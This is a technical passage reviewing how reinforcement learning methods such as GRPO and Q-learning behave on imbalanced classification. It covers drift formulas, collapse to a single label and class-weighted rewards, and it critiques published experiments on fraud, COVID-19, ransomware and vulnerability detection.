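If the bracket in the drift formula equals 1, a policy needs about 13 units of training time to recover from s = 0.1 to 0.5, 108 from 0.01, and 1,013 from 0.001. Recovering from a collapse takes as long as the collapse did if the drift is equally strong in both directions. However, a pretrained language model may start with a strong preference for one label, without going through a collapse.

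These times assume that the policy follows the average gradient exactly. In practice it learns from sampled answers, and a nearly constant policy rarely samples the other label. At s = 0.01, a group of eight answers contains at least one "positive" with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses this calculation to explain how GRPO loses rare but correct ways of solving mathematical problems. It concludes that a solution cannot recover once its probability is far below one divided by the group size. That conclusion is too strong for a two-label classifier, because the average update still raises s, and the effect will show over enough groups. At s = 0.01, a batch of 32 inputs with eight answers each would contain two or three positive answers on average.

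The gradient is also noisy because so few samples are informative. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyse a language model that earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the probability of a right answer, a share 1 − p of the samples gives no gradient, and the variance of the estimate is proportional to p(1 − p). As p becomes small, the average gradient falls faster than the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a single sample equals the average gradient at p = 0.5 and is about ten times as large at p = 0.01.

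Li and Ng also show that a policy that is certain of a wrong answer has zero gradient. They call this a spurious local optimum, but note that it is strictly a local minimum, since any shift towards the right answer would increase the reward. The reward is so flat around that point that training barely changes the policy. A policy with finite log-odds is never completely certain, so a collapsed classifier is only close to such a point, and its gradient is tiny rather than zero.

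*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls a policy saturated when it is nearly deterministic, and reports that the standard gradient estimator needs a very large amount of experience to move away from a bad saturated policy. Noisy updates or earlier training on a slightly different task can saturate a policy. The paper proposes an estimator that uses noise in the rewards, and errors in the network that predicts them, to help the policy escape.

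### The drift under GRPO

GRPO changes the drift because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. On a positive example, the policy gives the correct answer, "positive", with probability s. In a large group, the rewards have a standard deviation of G1 √(s(1 − s)). After normalisation, the advantage is √((1 − s)/s) for "positive" and −√(s/(1 − s)) for "negative". G1 cancels, as in the earlier example with eight answers.

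Weighting each answer's update by its probability gives an upward push of √(s(1 − s)) on the log-odds. On a negative example G0 cancels in the same way, and the push has the same size but points down. Averaged over the dataset,

drift of z = (2b − 1) √(s(1 − s)).

The square root agrees with a general result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025). With right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a right answer, while plain policy gradients maximize p. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and multiplying the plain drift by it gives the square root.

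The GRPO drift formula contains the base rate but no rewards, so scaling the rewards on legitimate transfers by λ = 1/99 leaves the drift at −0.98 √(s(1 − s)) when 1% of transfers are fraudulent. The same scaling reduces the plain policy-gradient drift to zero.

The cancellation also affects policies that use their inputs. For inputs with the same posterior p(x), the derivation applies with p(x) in place of b, so GRPO makes "positive" more likely only if p(x) is above 1/2. Changing the rewards doesn't move this threshold as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones for both classes. In the earlier example, the chance of fraud after an alarm was 0.139, and with λ = 1/99 the best policy was to follow the alarm. GRPO would train the policy to ignore the alarm and answer "negative" every time, which earns 0 per transfer instead of 0.015. Longer training would only reinforce this constant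 policy.

A designer who wants to weight the classes under GRPO has to apply the weights after the normalisation. If w1 and w0 multiply the normalised advantages on positive and negative examples, the drift becomes

[b w1 − (1 − b) w0] √(s(1 − s)),

and setting w1 = 1 and w0 = 1/99 reduces it to zero in the fraud example. Li and colleagues multiply the advantage by a class weight in this way, and their method also omits the division by the standard deviation. Their stated reason is that the division can give easy examples too much influence, not that it cancels class weights.

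Another solution is to balance each batch, which makes b equal to 1/2. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would also preserve the class weights, since all inputs would share one divisor. The small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but this matters only when the constant is comparable in size to the standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that increasing the constant brings the objective closer to the plain probability of a right answer.

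The square root also seems to make recovery easier, but only for very large groups. Between s = 0.5 and s = 0.01, √(s(1 − s)) falls fivefold, while s(1 − s) falls 25-fold. The table applies Davis and Recht's formula for any group size to groups of eight. Each number is the average upward push on the log-odds from one positive example, with a reward gap of 1 for the plain policy gradient.

| Training method | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
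|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.026 |
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With groups of eight, the push is 18 times weaker at s = 0.01 than at s = 0.5, so GRPO loses most of the benefit of the square root when one label becomes rare.

### A push towards "safe" on balanced data

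Balancing the classes removes the drift only if a right answer is equally easy to give for both classes. Consider again a model that must name the type of weakness when it reports vulnerable code. Half the functions are vulnerable. The model answers "vulnerable" with probability s for every function, and on vulnerable code it then names an acceptable type with probability q. Assume that q stays fixed while s changes.

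On vulnerable code, a right answer now has probability sq instead of s. Changing the log-odds of "vulnerable" changes this probability at the rate q s(1 − s). GRPO divides by the standard deviation for a success probability of sq, so the upward push is

q s(1 − s) / √(sq(1 − sq)).

On repaired code, the answer "safe" is right with probability 1 − s, and the downward push is still √(s(1 − s)). The upward push is therefore smaller than the downward one by the factor

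√( q(1 − s) / (1 − sq) ).

At q = 0.3 and s = 0.5, this factor is 0.42. The upward push is 0.21 and the downward push is 0.50, so on average the model moves towards "safe" even though the classes are equally frequent. As s falls, the factor rises to √q, or 0.55, but never reaches 1, so the model still drifts towards "safe" at every value of s. Groups of eight make the imbalance somewhat worse, with a factor of about 0.36 at s = 0.5.

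If the model can't tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones, "always safe" is the best policy under this reward. But a model that could learn to tell them apart, and hasn't yet, drifts toward that policy in the same way. Its policy may become nearly constant before it gets good at recognising weaknesses.

A class weight on the normalised advantages can offset the difference. At q = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the right weight is 1/0.42, or about 2.4, for very large groups and 2.8 for groups of eight. Whether the model escapes also depends on whether q stays fixed. GRPO rewards naming the correct vulnerability type over naming a wrong one, so q should rise during training and weaken the push towards "safe". But q can rise this way only while the model still reports enough vulnerabilities to learn from, because a model that answers "safe" gets no feedback on which type it would have named.

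### Groups with zero advantage

A GRPO group contributes nothing when its answers are all right or all wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, this happens in a group of n with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For a two-label policy with s = 0.01 and groups of eight, that probability is 92.3%, whichever class the example belongs to. On frauds, almost all of these groups are all wrong.

The remaining groups mostly contain a single "positive" answer, whose advantage is about +2.65 on a fraud and −2.65 on a legitimate transfer. About 773 of every 10,000 groups contain a positive answer. With 1% fraud, only about 8 of those concern frauds and push the policy towards "positive", while about 765 concern legitimate transfers and push it further towards "negative".

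Counting zero-advantage groups separately for each class helps show whether the policy has collapsed. If nearly all groups are entirely right on one class and entirely wrong on the other, the policy is close to constant. The overall proportion of zero-advantage groups can't show this by itself, because a very accurate classifier also produces groups in which all answers agree.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured how much such groups can hold back training in mathematics rather than classification. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, with four answers per problem. In one run, 69% of the 800 groups logged had zero advantage (55% were entirely wrong and 14.5% entirely right). The formula would predict only 32% if the model had a 25% chance of success on every problem.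 The actual share was higher because the model almost always failed on some problems and almost always succeeded on others.

They then replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. When every answer in a group is wrong, training now discourages all of them instead of ignoring the group. Accuracy on the test problems, averaged over seven runs, was 73.8% with this change and 28.4% with a version of GRPO that normalises by the standard deviation. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

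Lost signal probably explains some of this difference, but other evidence makes the size of the difference hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues calculate that the average gradient at a success probability of 25% is 2.0 with the fixed reference and about 1.4 with GRPO, a much smaller difference than the one in accuracy. They take this to mean that the number of groups with any signal matters more than the average gradient. However, the untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test but solved 81.4% of 200 problems at the first attempt in a separate test, which used random sampling and allowed up to 512 new tokens per answer. This suggests that some of the improvement in the main test came from changes in the form or length of the answers rather than from better arithmetic.

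Larger groups also removed most of the difference. With eight answers per problem, GRPO reached 81.7% and the fixed reference 85.8%. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, models trained with groups of eight averaged 32.3% with GRPO and 29.3% with the fixed reference over three runs.

In a two-label task, a fixed reference could help more directly than in mathematics, because discouraging "negative" necessarily makes "positive" more likely, whereas discouraging one wrong number leaves countless others. At s = 0.01 and with groups of eight, about 47% of the upward push on frauds would come from groups with no positive answers. The average drift, however, would be that of a plain policy gradient with both gaps equal to 2, which is 2s(1 − s)(2b − 1). On imbalanced data this still points towards the majority class, because the many entirely correct groups on legitimate transfers now reinforce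 "negative" too. A fixed reference therefore doesn't replace balanced batches or class weights.

### Exploration and Q-learning

Policy-gradient methods sample labels from the policy they are training, so a label that becomes rare is also rarely tested. A common countermeasure is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the label probabilities spread out. If τ is the strength of the bonus and D is the bracketed term in the first drift formula, the drift of the shared log-odds becomes s(1 − s)(D − τz), and the policy stops at z = D/τ instead of becoming ever more certain.

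In the fraud example, D is −1.96. A bonus with τ = 0.5 would stop the policy at s = 0.02, and keeping s at 0.1 would require τ = 0.89. At that strength, a policy that had learned to recognise clearly legitimate transfers would still flag almost 10% of them, so the designer would have to reduce the bonus later. The bonus's gradient also contains the factor s(1 − s), which is small once the policy has nearly collapsed, so the bonus is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

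An agent that tries every answer can still settle on one if the updates keep favouring the common one. Sinha and colleagues trained a GRPO agent with an entropy bonus on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent found both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. A language model that reasons before it answers may face a similar imbalance if many more lines of argument lead to "safe" than to "vulnerable". The comparison is loose because both destinations in the grid were right, while only one label is right for a given function.

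Their remedy divides each reward by the share of answers in the group that gave the same result. Applied to plain policy gradients with rewards of 1 and 0 and exact probabilities, this would change the drift of the shared log-odds to b − s. The policy would then settle at the base rate, as a supervised classifier does, and keep a useful signal from missed frauds. But the published method then applies GRPO's usual normalisation to the adjusted rewards. In a two-label group, all right answers have one adjusted reward and all wrong answers another, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the adjustment, just as it removes class weights. The method's gains come from tasks with many valid answers. In one such task, a model asked to list all the causal diagrams that fit some data found 44% of them with the adjustment and 16% with ordinary GRPO.

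In Q-learning, the way the agent chooses a label is separate from the size of the update. If an agent picks one of two labels at random for 10% of its training examples, it answers "positive" on at least 5% of all examples, however strongly its estimates favour "negative". Each update is proportional to the error in the estimate and doesn't contain the factor s(1 − s). This comparison follows from the update rules, not from an experiment.

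A Q-learner can still go through a stage in which it gives every input the same label. Rubruck and colleagues prove that deep linear networks with bias terms first learn the best constant output when trained to minimise squared error, which Q-learning also minimises. In the fraud example, the best constant estimates are −0.98 for "positive" and +0.98 for "negative", so the agent labels every transfer "negative" except when it explores at random. It can stay in this stage for a long time, because only one training example in 2,000 is a fraud that it labels "positive" while exploring.

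But the Q-learner learns even from the frauds it misses. Each one earns −1 when the network predicted about +0.98, and this error stays large until the network learns to predict a lower reward for "negative" on frauds. Once that prediction falls below the estimate for "positive", the agent starts to flag frauds and earns +1 for each.

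## Experiments with small agents and class-weighted rewards

Q-learning can stop giving every input the same label, but this takes a long time when one class is rare. Lin and colleagues tried to help the rare class by scaling the common class's rewards by λ and ending an episode when the agent misclassifies a rare example. Later papers copied both measures. Researchers have since tried weighted rewards on hospital records and ransomware as well as on images and text.

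### Images and film reviews

Lin and colleagues created imbalanced data by discarding most of the positive examples from four standard datasets: film reviews (IMDB) and small images of digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The imbalance ratio ρ is the number of positive training examples divided by the number of negative ones. It ranged from 10% for the least imbalanced review set to 0.05% for the most imbalanced digit set, which had 27 positive images and 54,042 negative ones.

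They compared their Q-network with a network with nearly the same architecture, trained by supervised learning in six ways. One version had no correction for imbalance, and the others used duplicated rare examples, fewer common examples, a loss that counts both classes equally, a cost-weighted loss, or a decision threshold adjusted after training. The main score was the G-mean, the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls. A constant policy has a G-mean of 0 because its recall on one class is 0.

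The table gives the G-mean for four of the 23 settings, averaged over five runs.

| Data and ρ | Q-network | Cost-weighted loss | Adjusted threshold | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10% | 0.820 | 0.743 | 0.678 | 0.548 |
| Reviews, 2% | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.355 | 0.034 |
| Automobile pictures, 0.5% | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.901 | 0.579 |
| Digits, 0.05% | 0.941 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.694 |

The uncorrected network labelled almost every review "negative" when the ratio was 2%. If it labelled nearly all negative reviews correctly, its G-mean of 0.034 means that it recognised roughly 14 of the 12,500 positive reviews in the test set.

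The Q-network had the highest G-mean in 22 of the 23 settings. It led the best alternative by at most 0.026 on images and by 0.077 to 0.123 on reviews. When Lin and colleagues balanced the classes and used equal rewards, the Q-network and the supervised network both scored 0.864 on the reviews and differed by at most 0.006 on the images.

They also varied λ from ρ/20 to 20ρ and found that λ = ρ worked best. The threshold rule explains why. With P positive and N negative training examples, ρ is P/N, so the threshold becomes

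t = λ / (1 + λ) = P / (P + N) = b.

The best policy then answers "positive" whenever an example is more likely to be positive than the average training example. This maximizes balanced accuracy, and the G-mean also favours classifiers that do well on both classes. At ρ = 1%, the sweep moved the threshold from about 0.0005 to 0.17, a range that includes the base rate of 0.0099. The best λ depends on the score used. If Lin and colleagues had scored their agents by plain accuracy on data with the same mix, λ = 1 would have been best under the rule.

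Setting λ to ρ should also help during training. With equal rewards, the best constant estimates for the two labels are far apart, so the network has to learn a lot about an example before it changes the label. With λ = ρ and future rewards left out, both constant estimates are 0, so even a small learned difference between two inputs can give them different labels. In a related argument about the loss, Lin and colleagues say that the rewards of both classes have the same total influence on the network's updates when λ = ρ.

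### Hospital patients and more than two classes

Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for multi-class imbalanced training*, extended the design to any number of classes. A label on an example of class k earns +λₖ if it is right and −λₖ if it is wrong, with

λₖ = (1/Nₖ) / Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ)²,

where Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k. The denominator is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

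If pₖ is the probability that an input belongs to class k, the label with the highest expected reward is the one with the largest pₖλₖ. Since λₖ is proportional to 1/Nₖ, this is the class with the highest ratio of probability to base rate. With two classes, the threshold is again the base rate.

Their agent used a dueling double Q-network. A dueling network estimates the value of the input separately from the advantage of each label. A double Q-network uses one copy of the network to select the next label and another to estimate its value, which reduces overestimates. As in the earlier design, an episode ended when the agent misclassified an example of a minority class.

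One task was to recognise COVID-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of emergency patients. Yang and colleagues trained on data from Oxford with one infected patient for every 20 others, then tested on 72,223 patients from four hospital trusts. They compared their agent with a neural network and with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained three versions of each comparison model, one with no correction for class imbalance, one with synthetic minority examples, and one with class weights inversely proportional to class frequency. The ratio between these weights matched the ratio between the agent's rewards.

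With an unadjusted decision threshold, the uncorrected neural network found 24% of the infected patients on average. Class weights raised this to 70%, and the reinforcement-learning agent found 81%. The weights therefore account for most of the difference between the uncorrected network and the agent. The same weights helped XGBoost much less, raising the share it found from 34% to 46%.

Yang and colleagues also tested the simpler Q-network of Lin and colleagues with the same training procedure. It found 93% of the infected patients but recognised only 11% of the uninfected ones, so its balanced accuracy was about 52%, close to that of a policy that labels every patient as infected. The weighted rewards and the early ending had moved this agent towards the minority class without making it a useful classifier. The double Q-network without the dueling part found 84% of the infected patients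 and recognised 36% of the uninfected ones.

Inverse-frequency rewards make always answering "positive" and always answering "negative" equally good, so a small error in the estimates can push most labels into either class. Ending episodes early favours "positive", because that answer never ends an episode. Either effect may have contributed to the result. Tuning may also have contributed, because Yang and colleagues used their own agent's settings for the double Q-network without the dueling part instead of tuning it separately.

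At all four trusts, their agent ranked patients by risk less accurately than each of the six supervised models. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random infected patient a higher score than a random uninfected one. The agent's AUROC was between 0.831 and 0.867, below that of every supervised model at the same trust. Its advantage before threshold adjustment therefore came from where it drew the line between the classes, and the supervised models could have found more infections with a different threshold.

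Yang and colleagues did adjust the thresholds in another comparison, aiming for a recall of 90% on infected patients. Their agent then had the highest G-mean at three of the four trusts, and weighted XGBoost had the highest at the fourth. But the agent fell further short of the target than most of the supervised models did. Its recall on infected patients was 81% to 84%, compared with 85% to 88% for the weighted neural network. It raised fewer false alarms, which increased its G-mean. Part of its lead may therefore reflect a different balance between missed infections and false alarms.

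Results were closer on the task with five classes. Yang and colleagues trained an agent on 18,076 intensive-care cases to predict which of five acute events a patient had, with class shares between 8.7% and 33.6%. Mean recall across the classes was 0.748 for the agent, 0.744 for weighted XGBoost and 0.733 for unweighted XGBoost. The agent's recall also varied slightly less between classes, with a standard deviation of 0.126 compared with 0.142 for weighted XGBoost. On renal events, the hardest class, the agent identified 54.5% of cases and weighted XGBoost identified 51.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

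Comparing the preprint with the journal version suggests caution about differences this small. In the preprint, Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022) gave a mean recall of 0.601 for the double Q-network without the dueling part. In the journal version it is 0.671, while the figures for their main agent are unchanged. That difference of 0.07 is much larger than the main agent's lead of 0.004 over weighted XGBoost.

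### A ransomware detector with a 4:1 penalty

Weighted rewards can also reflect how serious an error is when the classes are equally common. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained agents to detect ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. They ran 1,000 ransomware samples and 1,000 harmless programs in an isolated test system and described each program's behaviour with 103 numbers. They used two kinds of Q-network and two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. Every episode went through all the training examples, regardless of the agent's answers.

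They compared two reward functions. The symmetric one gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The asymmetric one also gives +1 for a right answer, but −2 for missed ransomware and −0.5 for a false alarm. Ferdous and colleagues describe this as a 4:1 ratio between the costs of the two errors. The ratio of the penalties is indeed 4:1, but decisions depend on the reward gaps:

G1 = 1 − (−2) = 3

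G0 = 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5

The gaps have a ratio of 2:1, and the threshold is 1.5 / (1.5 + 3) = 1/3. Ferdous and colleagues calculate the same 2:1 ratio and call it the effective pressure against missed detections. If they had kept the same penalties but given 0 instead of +1 for right answers, the ratio would have been 4:1 and the threshold 1/5.

The asymmetric reward reduced missed ransomware by 43% and increased the false-alarm rate by 0.20 percentage points in one setting. In that setting, a double Q-network with a discount factor of 0.1 missed 8 of the 1,000 ransomware samples instead of 14 and raised 9 false alarms instead of 7. (Another table in the paper gives 13 misses for the symmetric reward, which would make the reduction 38%.)

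Ferdous and colleagues present the 43% reduction in their abstract as an average over all configurations. In their pooled results, the share of ransomware samples missed fell from 3.01% to 2.22%, a smaller reduction of about 26%. But all four algorithms missed fewer samples with the asymmetric reward, and each difference was statistically significant.

The number of false alarms also varied. The table shows the double Q-network's errors per 1,000 programs of each class at the same discount factor, for all three random seeds. It uses 14 misses for the disputed value.

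| Seed | Misses, symmetric | Misses, asymmetric | False alarms, symmetric | False alarms, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 123 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| 456 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

On average, the asymmetric reward prevented about 4.7 misses and added about 5.3 false alarms. That is worthwhile when a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm, but much less favourable than the result for seed 456 alone, where total errors fell from 21 to 17. Lowering the threshold alone should not improve accuracy on balanced data if the classifier is already close to optimal, so part of this improvement was probably chance.

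The asymmetric reward also lowered the policy-gradient agents' average miss rates, from 3.9% to 2.5% for PPO and from 4.7% to 4.0% for A2C. Class weights cancel in GRPO but not in these two methods. The data had no majority class, so the experiment doesn't test whether weights prevent collapse onto one.

A high discount factor mostly made results worse. With the symmetric reward, A2C missed 2.6% of ransomware at a discount factor of 0.1 and 4.9% at 0.99. In this environment, an answer has no effect on later examples, so the expected future reward is the same for both labels. Giving future reward more weight adds noise to the training signal but no information about the current program.

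### Does reinforcement learning itself protect the rare class?

Lin and colleagues call deep reinforcement learning "ideally suitable" for imbalanced data because its rewards can give more weight to the minority class. *RLAS-BIABC* (Gharagozlou, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) repeats the argument in almost the same words for a system that selects answers to questions. But this benefit comes from unequal weights, which a supervised loss can also have. With equal rewards, a Q-learner's best policy may still be to ignore the minority class.

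To show that reinforcement learning adds a benefit, an experiment has to compare it with supervised learning that uses the same class weights. If episodes can end early, the experiment also has to vary the termination rule separately from the class weights.

| Study | Supervised comparison with weights | Same ratio as the rewards? | Effect of weights separated from early ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
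| Lin and colleagues | Cost-weighted loss | Ratio not stated | No |
| Yang and colleagues, more than two classes | Neural network and XGBoost | Yes | No |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Three models, with stated weights of 5:1 | No, the reward gaps are 2:1 | Yes, episodes never end early |

The two kinds of training in Lin and colleagues' comparison also differed in other ways. The supervised networks used cross-entropy or a related loss, twice the Q-network's learning rate, and early stopping based on a tenth of the training data. Any of these could affect a network trained on only 250 positive reviews. The near-equal results on balanced data suggest that the Q-network had no large general advantage, but the cause of its lead on imbalanced reviews remains unclear.

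The supervised models in the ransomware study are harder to interpret. Ferdous and colleagues write that these models used a weight of 5 for misses and 1 for false alarms. In the training loss, such weights should produce a threshold of 1/6 and, when a model's two classes overlap in a similar way, more false alarms than misses. Logistic regression instead missed 25 of 1,000 ransomware samples and raised 6 false alarms. The fully connected neural network missed about 25 and raised 12. Perhaps Ferdous and colleagues used the weights only to score these models.

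Even if the weights did enter the loss, the ransomware results don't show that reinforcement learning is generally better than supervised learning. The selected double Q-network missed 8 samples, but with the same reward, discount factor and seed, PPO missed 23 and A2C missed 28. The supervised neural network did about as well as these two policy-gradient agents. The double Q-network missed only 14 samples even with symmetric rewards, so most of its lead over the supervised network came from something other than the asymmetric reward. Ferdous and colleagues also selected it for its low miss rate on the test data, so the reported lead is somewhat optimistic.

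The ransomware paper suggests that the agent benefits from shuffling the examples in every episode because difficult samples repeatedly produce large updates. Supervised training usually shuffles its examples too, and cross-entropy also produces larger updates for examples that the model gets badly wrong. This mechanism is therefore no clear reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

The argument for ending episodes early is also weak. Yang and colleagues write in the preprint that the agent can learn a relationship between inputs and labels only if its answer affects what happens next. But a contextual bandit learns this relationship without that effect, and so did the ransomware agents.

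Lin and colleagues end an episode when the agent misses a rare example, to get a better mix of classes among the stored examples. This barely changes the mix, because each episode starts with a new shuffle and the stored examples are therefore close to one long random sequence. With N common and P rare examples in the dataset, even an agent that misses every rare example sees an average of N/(P + 1) common examples before each miss, compared with N/P common examples per rare one in the full dataset. The rare class therefore becomes only 0.4% more frequent relative to the common class when there are 250 rare examples, and 3.7% when there are 27.

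At the discount factor of 0.1 that Lin and colleagues used, ending episodes early also has almost no effect on the best policy. Removing this rule should therefore make little difference, and the weights more likely protect the rare class. This prediction comes from the formulas, because Lin and colleagues kept the rule in all their imbalanced experiments.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning has an advantage beyond the weights comes from a related problem. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, tried to make COVID-19 detection equally reliable for patients of different ethnicities. Their weights depended on how common each ethnic group was in the data, and so addressed imbalance between groups rather than labels. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent and a supervised neural network, each with and without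 weights, and measured how much recall on infected patients varied between groups.

At the Birmingham trust, weights reduced the standard deviation of the agent's recall across groups from 0.155 to 0.057. The neural network's was 0.069 without weights and 0.070 with them. The agent's recall was therefore much less even than the network's without weights, but slightly more even with them. The weighted agent's recall also varied less at the other two outside trusts. In a separate task, predicting the discharge status of intensive-care patients, the weighted agent and the weighted network both had a standard deviation of 0.032.

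## Experiments with language models trained as classifiers

A language model may favour one label before reinforcement learning begins because of its earlier training. It also often has to produce more than a label to earn the full reward. Both factors can push it towards a single answer even when the classes are equally common.

### A reward for naming the weakness

Li and colleagues observed the most complete collapse among these experiments, in vulnerability detection. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model's analyses, then ran GRPO from that checkpoint with two different rewards. One depended on whether the model correctly classified a function as vulnerable or safe, and the other on whether it identified the right type of weakness.

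Only the reward for the type made the model call every function safe, but both runs ended with a lower score than the checkpoint they started from. The data, starting model and algorithm were the same in both runs, so the reward probably caused the difference. Chance is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

Li and colleagues blame the difficulty of naming the right type. Even DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, named the recorded type in only 34.5% of its 5,527 correct "vulnerable" answers on the test functions. With q = 0.345, the threshold for typed answers is 1/1.345, so even DeepSeek-R1 should report a vulnerability only when it estimates the probability of one to be at least 74%. A model with 4 billion parameters probably names the type less reliably, which would raise the threshold.

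These numbers support the explanation but don't prove it. Li and colleagues didn't publish how often the collapsing model named the right type or how its label probabilities changed during training, so it is unclear whether "always safe" was the best policy the model could have learned.

Some of the preference for "safe" may also predate reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues tested models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. In 87.61% of its paired answers, the original Qwen3-4B reported the flaw in question in neither version. This figure is only an upper limit on how often the model called both versions safe, because it includes answers that reported some other flaw. Such answers appear to be common for DeepSeek-R1, which reported the flaw in question in neither version in 69.37% of its paired answers, even though it labeled as vulnerable at least 84% of the vulnerable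 functions with a recorded vulnerability type.

The table shows two simpler rates, also from the published pair results. A report counts in either column only if it identifies the flaw that the repair removed.

| Model | Reports the flaw in vulnerable code | Reports the flaw in repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| After imitation training | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| GRPO with a reward for correctness (MARCO) | 12.9% | 3.0% |
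| VULPO | 28.0% | 11.6% |

MARCO is an earlier training method that Li and colleagues reimplemented for comparison. The model trained with it reports the flaw less often than the imitation-trained model on both kinds of code, as would be expected if it were drifting towards answering "safe". The comparison is inexact because the two models share a base model but may not have started from the same checkpoint.

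VULPO, the method Li and colleagues propose, finds many more flaws. It also reports the flaw in repaired code about twice as often as the imitation-trained model. The average of its recall on vulnerable code and its success rate on repaired code is 58.2%, compared with 56.0% after imitation training. Most of the improvement in F1, from 28.26 to 40.09, therefore reflects a greater willingness to report flaws, with a smaller improvement in telling the two versions apart. (F1 here applies to the vulnerable class and runs from 0 to 100.)

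### How much the label weight helps

VULPO calculates the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = w_l · w_s · (rᵢ − mean(r)).

The label weight w_l is greater than 1 for vulnerable functions and equal to 1 for repaired ones. Since the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, larger rewards produce larger updates. The sample weight w_s is about 1 when half of the eight answers to a function are right, higher when fewer are, and lower when more are.

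Li and colleagues introduced the sample weight to help with difficult functions, but it should also counteract a drift towards answering "safe". A model that answers "safe" too often is mostly wrong on vulnerable code and mostly right on repaired code, so the weight enlarges the updates from vulnerable functions and shrinks those from repaired ones, without using the labels. It can't help when all eight answers earn the same reward.

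To measure the effect of the weights, Li and colleagues trained the model with each combination of the two.

| Label weight | Sample weight | Both versions right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19.91% | 36.67 |
| Yes | No | 20.58% | 38.52 |
| No | Yes | 20.13% | 37.33 |
| Yes | Yes | 22.60% | 40.09 |

The label weight alone raises F1 by 1.85 points. But the model without either weight scores 8.4 points higher than the imitation-trained model, so it can't have collapsed. Something other than the weights must have prevented the failure seen with the reward for the weakness type.

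One candidate is the more detailed reward. A wrong verdict earns −0.4, while a right one earns 0.4, plus up to 0.2 for pointing to the relevant code and up to 0.4 for a correct explanation. A second language model judges all three parts. Answering "safe" alone therefore no longer earns the full reward on repaired code, because the model also has to explain how the repair prevents the flaw. When Li and colleagues removed the rewards for location and explanation, training became unstable and produced the worst results of the three rewards they compared.

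Another possible explanation is a change in what counts as a wrong verdict. On repaired code, the judge accepts an answer that reports a different flaw, as long as it doesn't claim that the repaired flaw remains. The model is therefore penalized less for reporting vulnerabilities in repaired code. Like the similar scoring rule in *From SFT to RL*, this change could move the threshold back towards 1/2 without any label weight, which would also explain why the label weight adds so little.

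The paper doesn't separate these changes from the removal of the standard deviation. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether adding the label weight to the run that collapsed would have prevented the failure. The table gives one value for each combination, so differences of one or two points could also come from variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues varied the label weight. The model was most likely to classify both the flawed and repaired versions of a function correctly in at least one of eight attempts when the weight was moderate, and less likely when it was small or very large. They suggest that a large weight makes the model favour a narrow set of patterns that earn high rewards. A simpler explanation is that a large weight lowers the model's threshold for reporting a flaw. The model would then report more flaws in repaired code, which would reduce the score because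 a pair counts only if both answers are right. False-alarm rates for each weight could distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the combined scores.

The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. Li and colleagues checked 400 of its decisions by hand and found one error. With a different judge for the final test, VULPO's F1 was 39.04 instead of 40.09.

### A reward for marking unsupported passages

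A language model hallucinates when it writes something that its source material doesn't support. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to find such passages in summaries, answers to questions and descriptions based on structured data. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people had marked the unsupported parts. The detector writes out its reasoning, then lists the passages it classifies as unsupported. For a text without hallucinations, the right answer is an empty list.

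The model earns a reward of 1 for an empty list if the text is clean. In all other cases the reward is span-F1, which measures how well the passages the model listed overlap with the ones people marked. Precision is the share of listed characters that people had marked, recall is the share of marked characters that the model listed, and span-F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the unsupported phrase is 20 characters long and the model lists the whole 60-character sentence that contains it. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and the reward is only 0.5, although the model has found the error. On a text with no errors, the model earns the full reward by returning an empty list, which doesn't require it to mark exact boundaries.

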